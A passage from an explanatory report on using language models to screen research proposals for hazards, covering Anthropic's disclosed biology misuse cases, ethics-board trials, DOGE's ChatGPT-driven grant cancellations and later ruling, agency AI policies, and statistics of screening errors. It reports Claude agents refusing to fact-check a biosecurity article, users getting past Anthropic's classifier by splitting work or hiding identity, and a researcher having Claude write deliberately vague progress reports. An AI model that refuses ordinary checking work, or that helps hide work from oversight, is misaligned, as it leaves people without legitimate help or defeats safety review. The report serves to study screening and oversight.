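Refusals can also prevent screening. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes using a group of Claude agents to check the facts in a review article about biosecurity. Nearly every model he tried eventually began to refuse, apparently because the article discussed misuse and ways around safeguards, and he finished the checking by hand. A language model could refuse to read a hazardous proposal for the same reason. If the software then recorded an empty result as "no concerns", the most alarming proposals would be the most likely to pass. Any proposal that a model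 refuses to read should therefore go to a person.

### Five cases from Anthropic

Five cases of worrying biological research with Claude, made public on September 10, 2026, provide evidence from real use (Bettelheim and Owens, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's automatic classifier stopped only part of the work before the company eventually banned the accounts.

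| Research | What the classifier did | What else concerned Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application for making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the requests | The plan placed the work at a military research institute |
| Study of how bird flu adapts to mammals | Restricted the work to two older, weaker models | The researcher hid their location and identity |
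| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | Let it through | The account belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen customers |
| Collection of venom molecules, with AI software to optimise them | Mostly let it through | The molecules could paralyse as well as relieve pain, and the state supported the work |
| Redesign of toxins by computer | Mostly let it through | The researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports |

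The two grant applications are the closest public equivalent of a real test of screening research proposals for hazards. The classifier blocked the chikungunya application, which openly proposed enhancing a virus. It passed the orthopoxvirus application, which proposed weakening a virus by removing a gene, and Opus 5 drafted the whole document in about an hour. The distinction is defensible on the text alone. But as Anthropic points out, knowing which genes let a virus defeat the immune system is just as useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that ability.

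The venom project resembles the vaccine example even more closely. Its stated goal was to find new painkillers and other medicines, but the same software could have produced new poisons. Anthropic built the classifier mainly to stop novices from making known biological weapons, so it worked as intended when it let this research through. The company concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such technical work, and that screening also requires information about users and their institutions.

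Anthropic's investigators judged the cases, with some outside review. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who oversaw a review of US biosecurity preparedness under President Obama, read Anthropic's report before publication and said it supported concerns about bad actors using AI covertly. Another expert told the newspaper that nobody knows whether the research was meant for weapons. Anthropic doesn't accuse the scientists of intending harm. It withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and some technical details, so outsiders can't easily check its judgement.

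The table's miss rate of three in five can't be applied to hazardous research in general, because Anthropic chose these cases as examples and does not know how many similar projects it never noticed. Some users reached Claude through services that keep no record of their conversations. Others may have split their work into harmless-looking pieces or used a different company's model. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considered hostile and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search could not have found hazardous work by anyone else.

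Projects didn't always stay blocked after investigators found them. The chikungunya researchers regained access, and Claude later helped edit reports of their results. The reports emphasised the functions the virus had lost rather than those it had gained.

### What a proper test would need

Other kinds of screening show why results from one set of documents may not apply to another. Researchers who write systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a question, have tested language models against human decisions about which papers to include. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) collects many of these results. In one comparison, GPT-3.5 had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 71% on one review, but 96% and only 12% on another, where it would have kept almost nine in ten of the irrelevant papers. GPT-4's specificity also varied,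 from 99.6% on the first review to 85.5% on the second. These models are several generations old, but any screening model could vary in this way from one subject to the next.

*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) compared automatic screening with a committee's decisions on 959 applications to a national funding programme. The researchers gave a language model each proposal's stated objectives and strict rules for excluding proposals outside the programme's scope. With these rules, the model rejected many proposals that the committee had selected. The committee judged whether proposals suited the programme, not whether they were dangerous, so the error rate does not measure how well the model recognises hazards. But the study does show that a funder's past decisions can provide the labels for a test.

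Past decisions about hazards in AI research would be harder to find, since few committees have ever reviewed AI research for hazards. Someone would have to gather full plans, including the methods and release arrangements, and pay several experts to judge each one independently. They would also have to measure how much the experts agree, because a model can hardly be expected to match people who disagree with each other. Each hazardous plan should have a harmless counterpart on the same subject with similar vocabulary, so that a model couldn't succeed by spotting words like "exploit" or "virus".

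The organisers would also have to protect the plans, since a public collection of hazardous research ideas would itself be a hazard. Weidener and colleagues kept the text of their 15 clearly harmful requests private and published only digital fingerprints, which let outside researchers who obtain the text confirm that it is genuine. Keeping the plans private would also prevent AI developers from training their models on them.

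The collection would need to be fairly large. If a model caught 45 of 50 hazardous plans, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. At the lower end, the model would miss about one hazardous plan in five.

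## What happened when ethics boards and funders tried language models?

Ethics boards and funders have begun using language models to review research proposals, though rarely to look for hazards. The published trials for ethics boards are small, and none appears to have used a model from 2026. Funders have gone further. In 2025, US officials used ChatGPT to help choose humanities grants to cancel, and a federal judge ruled the cancellations unconstitutional in May 2026. A US health research agency is now piloting a more cautious approach, in which a model summarises proposals and people judge them.

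### A model trained on a board's own records

The most detailed plan for an ethics board to use language models is *Chat-IRB* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025), an essay in the Journal of Medical Ethics. It starts from the familiar complaint that boards are slow and inconsistent. One institutional review board (IRB) may exempt a study from review while another sends a very similar study to its full committee. Boards often have no searchable record of their past decisions, so members have to rely on memory.

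The essay proposes a separate model for each ethics board. The board would collect its past applications, consent forms, decision letters, minutes and policies, and the relevant law. Engineers would then fine-tune an existing model in two stages, first on general material about research ethics and then on the board's own records. They would also add a search function so that the model could look up similar past cases instead of relying only on its training. Before the board used the model, it would have to pass a test against the board's earlier decisions.

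Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest four uses:

- **Pre-review.** The model checks an application for missing information and possible ethical problems, and suggests whether it needs full review. Applicants could run the same check on a draft.
- **A preliminary report.** The model summarises the study, finds relevant precedents and gives a tentative view of the risks and benefits.
- **Consistency checks.** The model compares the board's planned decision with its past ones and points out any departure, which the board can then justify or reconsider.
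- **Help during the meeting.** Members ask the model for precedents, guidelines or literature.

The consistency check could also compare documents within a single project, such as the plan a funder approved, the plan the board received and the description in the consent form. AI research needs this comparison. In the Zurich experiment on Reddit, the researchers falsely told the model in their prompts that the users had consented. If the board had asked for the prompts, a model comparing them with the application might have detected the contradiction.

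However, a board's past decisions would be poor training data for a hazard screen. US boards must leave the long-range effects of research out of their risk assessments, so a model trained on their records would learn to ignore misuse. The essay acknowledges that old records can pass on a board's blind spots, but it focuses mainly on groups and types of research that boards have neglected.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues also worry that, under their own proposal, members might think less carefully once a model has done the first reading, and over time could lose some of their skill in ethical judgement. Researchers and the public might feel that the board had abandoned its duty. The essay recommends training for members, reminders in the model's output that it can't replace human judgement, and clear rules on when that judgement takes precedence.

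It also recommends regular audits that compare the model's first output with the board's final decision, and further training on the differences. But if members deferred to the model, their decisions would match its output even when it was wrong, and the audit would not reveal the errors. To avoid this, some members would have to judge a sample of applications before seeing the model's output.

The essay predicts that models will be less consistent across boards on social research than on medical research. Boards have figures on the side effects of a known drug, but they can reasonably disagree about the risk to a participant's reputation. The risk that a stranger will misuse a released AI model is even harder to estimate, because boards have no figures on how often it happens.

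The essay ends with a call for pilot studies. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) lists similar suggestions from other publications for using language models at several stages of ethics approval, from initial screening to comparing a study with the regulations. Some critics quoted in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, a news article in *Science* (Zhao, 2025), fear that commercial review boards, which charge for reviews, would use the technology to work faster but less thoroughly.

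### Three small trials

Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues at Hokkaido University tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could extract the main facts from a research protocol in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (2025). They used a fictional trial of the cancer drug trastuzumab that Japan's health ministry had published to train ethics reviewers. They wrote four sets of instructions, three for the protocol and one for its consent form, and ran each set ten times on each model.

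GPT-4o described the study's aims and background with full accuracy in eight of its ten runs, and GPT-4 did so in three. Both models were fully accurate every time on the study design and on the risks and benefits. But the instructions for risks and benefits specified which numbered sections to read, so that task was close to copying. Instructions for a hazard screen can't specify the sections in this way, because applicants don't put dangerous details in a labelled section.

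When the researchers gave GPT-4o a simpler instruction, to act as an IRB reviewer and extract the benefits to participants, it listed between three and eight benefits, with an average of 5.3, while the tailored instructions always produced the same two. The extra items included compensation for health risks and protection of personal information. These are obligations to participants rather than reasons to take part, so a board that counted them as benefits would judge the study too favourably.

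The trial measured reproducibility leniently. Fukataki and colleagues rated a task "high" if at least eight of the ten answers matched the protocol fully or partly. GPT-4 was therefore rated "high" for aims and background, even though seven of its ten answers matched only partly. One researcher marked all the answers. The models also had trouble with PDF files that had a complex layout or stored text as images, which could be a problem for screening proposals submitted in that form.

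The Hokkaido researchers acknowledge that this proves little. They tested only extraction, and plan to ask the models later to judge whether the study was ethical.

An earlier trial, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite in support of their plan, came closer to testing ethical judgement. Researchers gave four language models seven case studies and asked about the choice of participants, their vulnerability, the information they should receive, the balance of risks and benefits, and the use of a placebo. Each model identified several ethical issues in every case.

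The models did worse on whether a placebo was suitable, how to reduce risks and, in some cases, what the risks to participants were. Further prompts improved the answers, which is encouraging for a reviewer who uses a model as an assistant, but less so for an automatic screen. The researchers could tell when an answer was incomplete and ask again because they knew which issues each case contained, which nobody knows about a new proposal.

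The researchers also asked the models to write consent forms for the same cases. The forms contained all the basic elements, but some used jargon, understated the benefits or left out possible risks.

The British study *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* compared three models on a more routine task, checking participant information sheets against the standards of the Health Research Authority. These sheets explain a study to people who might join it. The models answered 32 standard questions about each of six clinical trial applications, and two reviewers assessed the answers blind.

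| Model | Average processing time | Answers rated "very good" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.2 minutes | 77.6% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.6 minutes | 56.7% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 23.3 minutes | 45.2% |

Claude also found more departures from the guidance than the other two and invented the least. Because the study used two blinded reviewers, these results are more trustworthy than a single researcher's marks, but six applications is a small sample. The models differed enough that a board's choice of product could matter as much as its decision to use AI at all.

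### Finding gaps and weighing risks

The models did best when the information they were asked for was either in the document or plainly missing from it. For example, a second reader can check in seconds whether an information sheet gives a contact for complaints. Deciding whether a risk is worth taking, by contrast, requires knowledge from outside the document and a view about how much harm is acceptable. The table applies this distinction to AI proposals.

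| Part of the plan | Is the information there? | Is the plan good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the vaccine model | Does the team state who will be able to download it? | Do the benefits of open release justify the risk of misuse? |
| Testing before release | Does the team name a test and a result that would stop the release? | Would that test detect the dangerous ability? |
| A trial of AI agents | Does the team list the systems that the agents can reach? | Is the sandbox strong enough for a thousand agents trained to hack? |

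A model that answered only the questions in the middle column would still be useful, because two criteria in the sample rubric, release and safeguards, depend partly on what applicants leave out, and a team can easily add a missing detail before review. But the middle column has little bearing on harmful capability, the criterion that matters most for the vaccine project. Applicants can also satisfy it more easily than the other column, since they can learn which sentences pass the model's check.

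No trials of 2026 models appear to have been published by early December, so it is not yet clear whether judgement has improved. Current models are far more capable and may well handle the placebo questions that earlier models had trouble with. Repeating the Hokkaido test would not be enough to find out, because GPT-4o already had a perfect score on three of its four tasks. A useful trial would have to test judgement instead, and include some studies that experienced reviewers had rejected.

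Boards should also be careful with products advertised for ethics work. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* cites a preliminary review of 42 such applications. Only four had been trained specifically for the task, one of them on a single consent form. Only five could describe what an IRB does, which research it reviews and what informed consent normally requires.

### How officials used ChatGPT to cancel humanities grants

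The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds history, literature, museums and similar work. In April 2025 it cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. In the court ruling, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) called this the largest mass termination of awarded grants in the agency's history.

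The decisions were largely the work of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that President Trump had set up in January. Trump had also ordered an end to government programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, looked for grants that conflicted with that order.

DOGE staff gave ChatGPT grant descriptions and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No", include a brief explanation and stay under 120 characters. The staff also searched the descriptions for words such as "Tribal", "Immigrant" and "Gay". The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* notes that they ran no similar searches for "white" or "heterosexual".

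One of the grants that ChatGPT flagged was for a new heating and air-conditioning system to protect the collections at the High Point Museum in North Carolina. ChatGPT answered "Yes" on the grounds that better preservation would help provide "greater access to diverse audiences". Eleven grants on the list involved such equipment, and ChatGPT flagged only two of them. The museum had already started the work when it lost the $349,000 grant, though it later recovered about 70% of the money.

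Another grant that officials labelled as DEI with ChatGPT's help was for *In the Shadow of the Holocaust*, an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. The judge cited it as one of many examples, according to *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, Associated Press, 2026).

ChatGPT checked 1,163 proposals and flagged 1,057 of them, or 91%. DOGE kept only 42. ChatGPT had left 106 unflagged, so at least 64 of those must have lost their grants anyway. The model's mistakes therefore explain only some of the lost grants, and a better prompt would not have saved every harmless project.

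Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, had told Fox in an email that many of the projects were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". He added that DOGE also wanted to reduce the deficit, and that the decision was DOGE's to make. Cavanaugh later testified that the team had not reduced the deficit, Rogelberg reported.

### The ruling of May 7, 2026

Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several people who had lost grants sued. On May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan ruled in their favour without a trial. Her 143-page opinion gave three main reasons, which Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) summarises:

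- DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants. Its staff had drafted and sent the termination letters, although the letters carried the name of the endowment's chairman.
- The cancellations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because officials had chosen projects for the views they expressed.
- They also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because officials had treated the mere presence of characteristics such as race or religion as a reason to withdraw money.

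The government had argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project" and that using it did not excuse otherwise unconstitutional conduct.

She permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. According to the Authors Guild, the government must withdraw every termination notice and restore the grants. The dispute has continued in the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York. One case there concerns whether the terminations violated equal protection, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group. The scholarly associations brought their own appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, with a hearing scheduled for May 29, according to ACLS (2026), one of those associations.

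### Lessons for a hazard screen

DOGE was screening for a political category, so the results don't show how well ChatGPT recognises hazardous research. But several of the mistakes in this case would also ruin a hazard screen.

The question was far too broad. Almost any project about people relates in some way to diversity, so ChatGPT was arguably following its instructions when it flagged the anthology. The record of Stanford's ethics panel suggests that a funder would have the same trouble if it asked whether an AI research proposal "relates at all" to misuse. If a screen flags nine proposals in ten, reviewers must either read nearly everything or accept the flags without checking them. A rubric with a definition for each score would make the funder decide in advance what counts as dangerous.

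Instructing the model to start with "Yes" or "No" made careful answers unlikely, because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end and so must choose before it has set out any evidence. The explanation that follows may simply defend that choice. A better prompt would ask the model to quote the relevant passages first and give a score last, and allow "not enough information" as an answer.

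ChatGPT was also given only short descriptions. A short description might be enough to recognise an air-conditioning project, but it can omit the detail that makes an AI project risky, such as the vaccine team's open release. If a funder has only a summary and the model flags it, the funder should request the full plan.

DOGE also gave the expert who objected no power to change the result. McDonald had recognised that many of the projects were harmless, but he left the decision to DOGE. A funder should therefore give its reviewers the authority to overrule a flag and should record how often they do, since a model that is never overruled is either remarkably accurate or not really being checked.

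Legal responsibility stays with the agency. A trial court's opinion does not bind other courts, and the constitutional rules in this case restrict the government, not private foundations. But a public funder is unlikely to escape blame for a decision by saying a model suggested it.

The equal-protection part of the ruling could affect hazard screening more directly. Anthropic concluded from its five biology cases that screening needs information about users and their institutions. But if a US agency's model gave proposals lower scores because of an applicant's national origin, the applicant could raise much the same objection as the scholars did. Export rules sometimes require an agency or university to consider nationality, so the agency would need a clear legal basis for each criterion of this kind and should not let the model apply its own.

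### A secure model at ARPA-H

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research, is trying language models in a more limited role through its Intelligent Generator of Research (IGoR) programme. IGoR aims to build AI systems that identify gaps in knowledge and design experiments for networks of laboratories to carry out. The agency expects to fund about three teams.

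Applicants first had to send a summary of up to five pages by June 25, 2026. The agency then advised each team whether to write a full proposal. Teams advised not to could still apply by the August deadline, which makes a mistake in the first reading easier to correct than a mistakenly cancelled grant.

According to ARPA-H's *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews*, language models help "organize, summarize, and surface key information" from the summaries, while human experts remain responsible for every evaluation and decision. The experts include specialists in contracting, regulation, engineering, product design, informatics and biomedical research. Biosecurity is not on the list, though AI would plan biological experiments in the IGoR programme.

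ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Intelligent Generator of Research* (2026), the solicitation that sets out the rules for applicants, adds technical safeguards. Under these, the agency sends text to the models only through secure connections and turns off external tools such as web search. Its contracts forbid suppliers from training public models on the text and restrict who can see it and how long anyone can keep it. The agency can also audit the records.

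Turning off web search protects applicants, because a search query could reveal an unpublished idea. But it would also make a hazard screen less effective, because the model couldn't check whether a similar tool is already public or who owns an applicant's foreign partner. A person would have to look these up.

ARPA-H's *Use of AI tools in ADVOCATE proposal reviews* describes the same arrangement as the IGoR announcement, but for a programme to develop AI agents for heart patients. The programme's solicitation is dated January 13, 2026. Neither announcement explains how the agency will find out whether a model's summary has left out something important.

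That could matter a great deal, because summarising a proposal involves deciding what a reviewer needs to know. Suppose the vaccine team's five pages contained one sentence about open release. A model asked for the scientific approach and the expected benefits might reasonably drop that sentence, and a busy reviewer might then miss the main hazard, even though the model had made no judgement about safety. To test for this, the agency could add a few risky details to sample proposals and count how many appear in the summaries.

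### Keeping proposals confidential

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) belongs to the same government department as ARPA-H but forbids its peer reviewers to use generative AI, including language models, to analyse grant applications or write critiques of them (*The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited*, 2023). Reviewers must sign an agreement to comply, and the rule also covers members of NIH's advisory councils. The only exception is for technology that a reviewer needs for accessibility, which they must disclose to NIH beforehand. NIH repeated the ban in *Apply Responsibly* (July 2025).

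NIH's main reason is confidentiality. Grant applications contain unpublished ideas that a competitor could copy, and a reviewer would have to give the model a lot of detail to get a useful critique. NIH argues that nobody can guarantee where an AI tool will send the data, who will see it or how someone might use it later.

ARPA-H chooses the tool itself and controls the data through contracts and technical limits. This addresses much of NIH's concern, which makes most sense when hundreds of outside reviewers each pick their own chatbot. ARPA-H must still trust the supplier. The solicitation restricts how long suppliers can keep the text but doesn't state a period, and its promise about training mentions only public models.

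The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of US science, took a position between the two. NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) bars reviewers from uploading proposals to "non-approved" AI tools and treats anything uploaded to a tool outside the agency's firewall as entering the public domain. NSF considered no tool available at the time safe enough, but the wording allows it to approve one later.

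The NIH rule is broader than its main reason requires. A reviewer who ran an open model on an offline computer would not send the application anywhere, but would still break the rule by using the model to write a critique. The notice applies to peer reviewers and council members, not to NIH's own staff. It therefore doesn't appear to prevent NIH from using a secure model to look for undeclared hazards in the life-science proposals its staff must check under the 2026 biosecurity policy.

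Confidentiality matters even more for hazardous research, because a leaked plan could help someone cause harm as well as steal an idea. Confidentiality has also slowed research on screening itself. Fukataki and colleagues tested a fictional protocol because they consider real ones too confidential to send to cloud-based models.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest that boards run smaller open models on their own servers. A funder could do the same for its most sensitive proposals. But a local model may give lower hazard scores than a hosted one, as gpt-oss-120b did in the screen of biology preprints, so the funder should test it against a stronger hosted model, using old proposals that are already public.

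## How much safety does a clean result show?

A clean result makes it less likely that a proposal is hazardous. How much less depends on the screen's sensitivity, the share of hazardous proposals it flags, which nobody appears to have measured for AI research proposals. Most cleared proposals will be harmless even if the screen works poorly, because most proposals are harmless.

### A worked example

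All the figures in this example are invented. A funder receives 10,000 proposals, of which 50 are hazardous, a base rate of 0.5%. Its screening model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so it flags 45 of the hazardous proposals and about 498 of the 9,950 harmless ones. About 8% of the 543 flags are correct, which means reviewers see about eleven false alarms for every hazardous proposal the model flags.

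The remaining 9,457 proposals get a clean result, and five of them are hazardous. A clean result lowers the chance that a proposal is hazardous from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 1,900.

That is a large improvement, but it's easy to exaggerate. The funder could truthfully say that 99.95% of its cleared proposals are harmless, but the figure would still be 99.7% if the model had caught only half of the hazards, and 99.5% if it had flagged nothing. The base rate matters just as much. If 5% of the proposals were hazardous, the same model would leave one hazard in about 180 cleared proposals, which is slightly worse than the 0.5% risk in the original example before screening.

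The cleared pile is also hard to check by sampling, which the US biosecurity policy allows for negative attestations. A random sample of 500 cleared proposals would have about a 76% chance of containing none of the five hazards. Even if its auditors recognised every hazard, the funder would have to read about 4,300 cleared proposals for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### Three ways to combine a model with human readers

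Suppose the funder's human reviewers catch 80% of the hazards in the proposals they read. The table compares three arrangements with two simpler alternatives.

| Arrangement | Proposals that people read | Hazards missed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No model and no reviewers | 0 | 50 |
| People read 543 proposals chosen at random | 543 | About 48 |
| People read only what the model flags | 543 | 14 |
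| People read everything, without a model | 10,000 | 10 |
| People read everything, and the model adds flags | 10,000 | About 1 |

If people read only the 543 flagged proposals, they catch 36 of the 45 hazards there. They miss the other nine, plus the five the model didn't flag, for a total of 14. That's four more than if they read everything, but they do about 95% less reading. The model is useful for choosing what to read, since 543 proposals picked at random would contain only two or three hazards, and reviewers would catch about two.

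The last arrangement misses the fewest hazards. The model flags nine of the ten that human reviewers miss, so only one gets past both. But this result assumes that a second reader follows up every flag and always reaches the right answer. If that reader also catches only 80% of hazards, about three get through. The result also assumes that the model's errors are independent of the reviewers' errors, meaning that a hazard the reviewers miss is no harder for the model than any other.

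### When people and the model miss the same hazards

Some hazards are probably hard for both people and the model to spot. In the worst case, all five of the hazards that the model misses are among the ten that people miss. Adding the model's flags to a full human reading would then leave five hazards undetected instead of one. But the same overlap would help a funder whose staff read only flagged proposals, because it would miss ten hazards instead of 14. Staff would miss the same ten if they read every proposal, since the model would screen out only hazards that they would have missed anyway.

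In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) used 114,229 past mammograms, with a cancer rate of 0.76%, to simulate an AI system that would remove low-risk scans from radiologists' workload. At one threshold, the system would have removed 75% of the scans and missed 223 of the 864 cancers. The radiologists had missed 148. Both missed 82 of the cancers, compared with about 38 expected if their errors had been independent. Some of the shared misses may have been tumours that nobody could have seen at the time. If the overlap in the funder's case were also about twice what would be expected by chance, two hazards would get past both the people and the model.

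In the same simulation, a more cautious threshold would have removed only 36% of the scans, but it would have missed 30 of the cancers that radiologists had originally caught, instead of 141.

Later diagnoses revealed the cancers that everyone had missed. Research proposals rarely get that kind of follow-up, so a risk that every reviewer misses can remain unknown. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* has a similar limitation. Two radiologists and three AI tools examined 3,902 scans for bleeding in the head, and experts rechecked only the 385 that at least one of the five had considered positive. The AI tools found eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed. Any bleeds that all five missed would be in the other 3,517 scans and would not have been counted.

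People and language models often notice different things. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) analysed 271 problems that human reviewers had raised in data-analysis projects and that all four AI agents had missed. Many were about what a result meant, or required subject knowledge that was not in the code. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that AI reviewers listed technical faults more exhaustively, while people concentrated on broader judgements. These findings support adding a model's flags to a full human reading, although both studies concerned scientific weaknesses, not hazards.

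### One model at many institutions

Shared blind spots become more serious when many institutions use the same model. Suppose 20 universities each receive a plan much like the vaccine team's, and each uses a screen that misses 10% of such hazards. If their errors were independent, about 18 universities would flag the plan and could warn the others. If all 20 used the same model with the same instructions, they would probably all flag it or all clear it. The average number of misses would still be two, but there would be about a 10% chance that no university flagged the plan.

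Running one model several times does little to solve this problem. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of copies of the same model on forecasting questions. It averaged 0.68, where 1 would mean identical errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

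Ten copies are therefore equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent copies. The screen of biology preprints used three runs, which would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent runs if hazard judgements were equally correlated.

Models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. So if every university buys the best model available, they may all miss the same risks.

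Kim and colleagues then simulated employers that each used a language model to choose a quarter of applicants for interview. With 20 employers each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Independent choices would have left out only 0.3%. In a hazard screen, the risk is that every model misses the same dangerous proposal, because proposals that no model flags go ahead.

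Using several different models catches more errors than running one model repeatedly. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, but running the same model three times caught no more than running it once. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also accumulate as a funder added models.

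### When is a review worth its cost?

A funder can use a simple rule and refer a proposal for expert review when the expected cost of serious harm (its probability multiplied by its cost) exceeds the cost of the review. This rule assumes that a review would prevent the harm. If a review would succeed only 80% of the time, the funder should reduce the expected cost of harm by a fifth before making the comparison.

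Suppose a review costs $2,000 and the harm would cost $100 million. The funder should then refer any proposal with more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing the harm. Suppose also that 1 in 100 hazardous proposals would cause the harm if nobody intervened.

| What the funder knows | Chance of serious harm | Expected cost of harm | Refer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 in 20,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
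| The model flagged it | About 1 in 1,200 | About $83,000 | Yes |
| The model cleared it | About 1 in 190,000 | About $530 | No |

In this case the screen cuts the cost of review from $20 million to about $1.1 million, because without it the rule would require reviewing all 10,000 proposals instead of only the flagged ones. But this saving depends on the sensitivity being 90%. If it were 60%, the expected harm from a cleared proposal would be about $2,100, and the rule would require reviewing every cleared proposal too. The same would be true at 90% sensitivity if the harm cost $1 billion, which is low for a pandemic.

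The model therefore has to be accurate about probabilities far smaller than anyone can easily check. To be 95% confident that the chance of harm is below 1 in 50,000, the funder would need to see about 150,000 cleared proposals go ahead without a disaster. At 10,000 proposals a year, that would take 15 years, and the model and the research would have changed long before then.

Letting a model apply the rule by itself would be risky. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written drafts of company figures and could look up the original statements one line at a time. In almost every review, it checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near the point where the costs in the prompt broke even. A small error in an estimated probability could cause the same switch in a screen, so the funder should calculate the threshold itself and have people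 read some cleared proposals regardless.

### Hazards that are easiest to miss

A sensitivity of 90% is an average, and it can hide a much lower sensitivity to unfamiliar hazards. Suppose 45 of the 50 hazardous proposals resemble known cases and five involve something new. A model that caught 43 of the familiar ones and two of the new ones would still score 90%, despite missing three of the five new hazards. A rubric and its test cases come from dangers that people have already recognised, so a test may not include any new ones.

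Models are also poor at noticing what a text leaves out. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system caught were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed a statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar weakness in language models that check medical notes against the transcript of a consultation. They gave models pairs of notes, one correct and one with a single error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the models scored the faulty note lower in 79–94% of pairs. When a fact was missing, they did so in only 50–63% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

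It helped to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, whereas different wording and repeated votes did not solve the problem. The best version caught 37% of the faulty notes, with false alarms on 6%. A hazard screen could use the same method with a fixed list of details that every plan should contain. Its task would be harder than that of the medical models, though, because it has no transcript showing what the team actually plans to do. Human readers may be more useful here, since Fox and colleagues cite another experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

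Some projects are dangerous only in combination. One team might publish data on mutations that help viruses escape immunity, a second might release a protein-design model, and a third might build an agent that operates laboratory equipment. A clean result could be correct for each proposal on its own, yet someone could combine the three products. A screen that checks one proposal at a time cannot detect this risk, so the funder would need to compare each new proposal with work it has already funded.

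Plans also change after a clean result. The vaccine team might promise to share its model only with registered researchers, then decide a year later to release it openly. A funder should require a new screen whenever a team changes who gets the results, what its agents can access or how many agents it runs.

### Do people trust automated advice too much?

All the figures for people and models working together are based on the assumption that reviewers read just as carefully after a clean result. They may read less carefully because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. Missing a problem because a clean result was falsely reassuring is an error of omission, but most recent experiments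 measure errors of commission.

In one of these experiments, reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI estimates. The AI improved their results overall, but wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made these mistakes larger but not more common.

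In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets answered, received advice and could then change their answers. They switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. These rates look low partly because the advice was often correct. When it was wrong, the chance of following it, estimated with a statistical model, was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The cadets knew more about AI, but the experiment could not establish that their training caused the difference.

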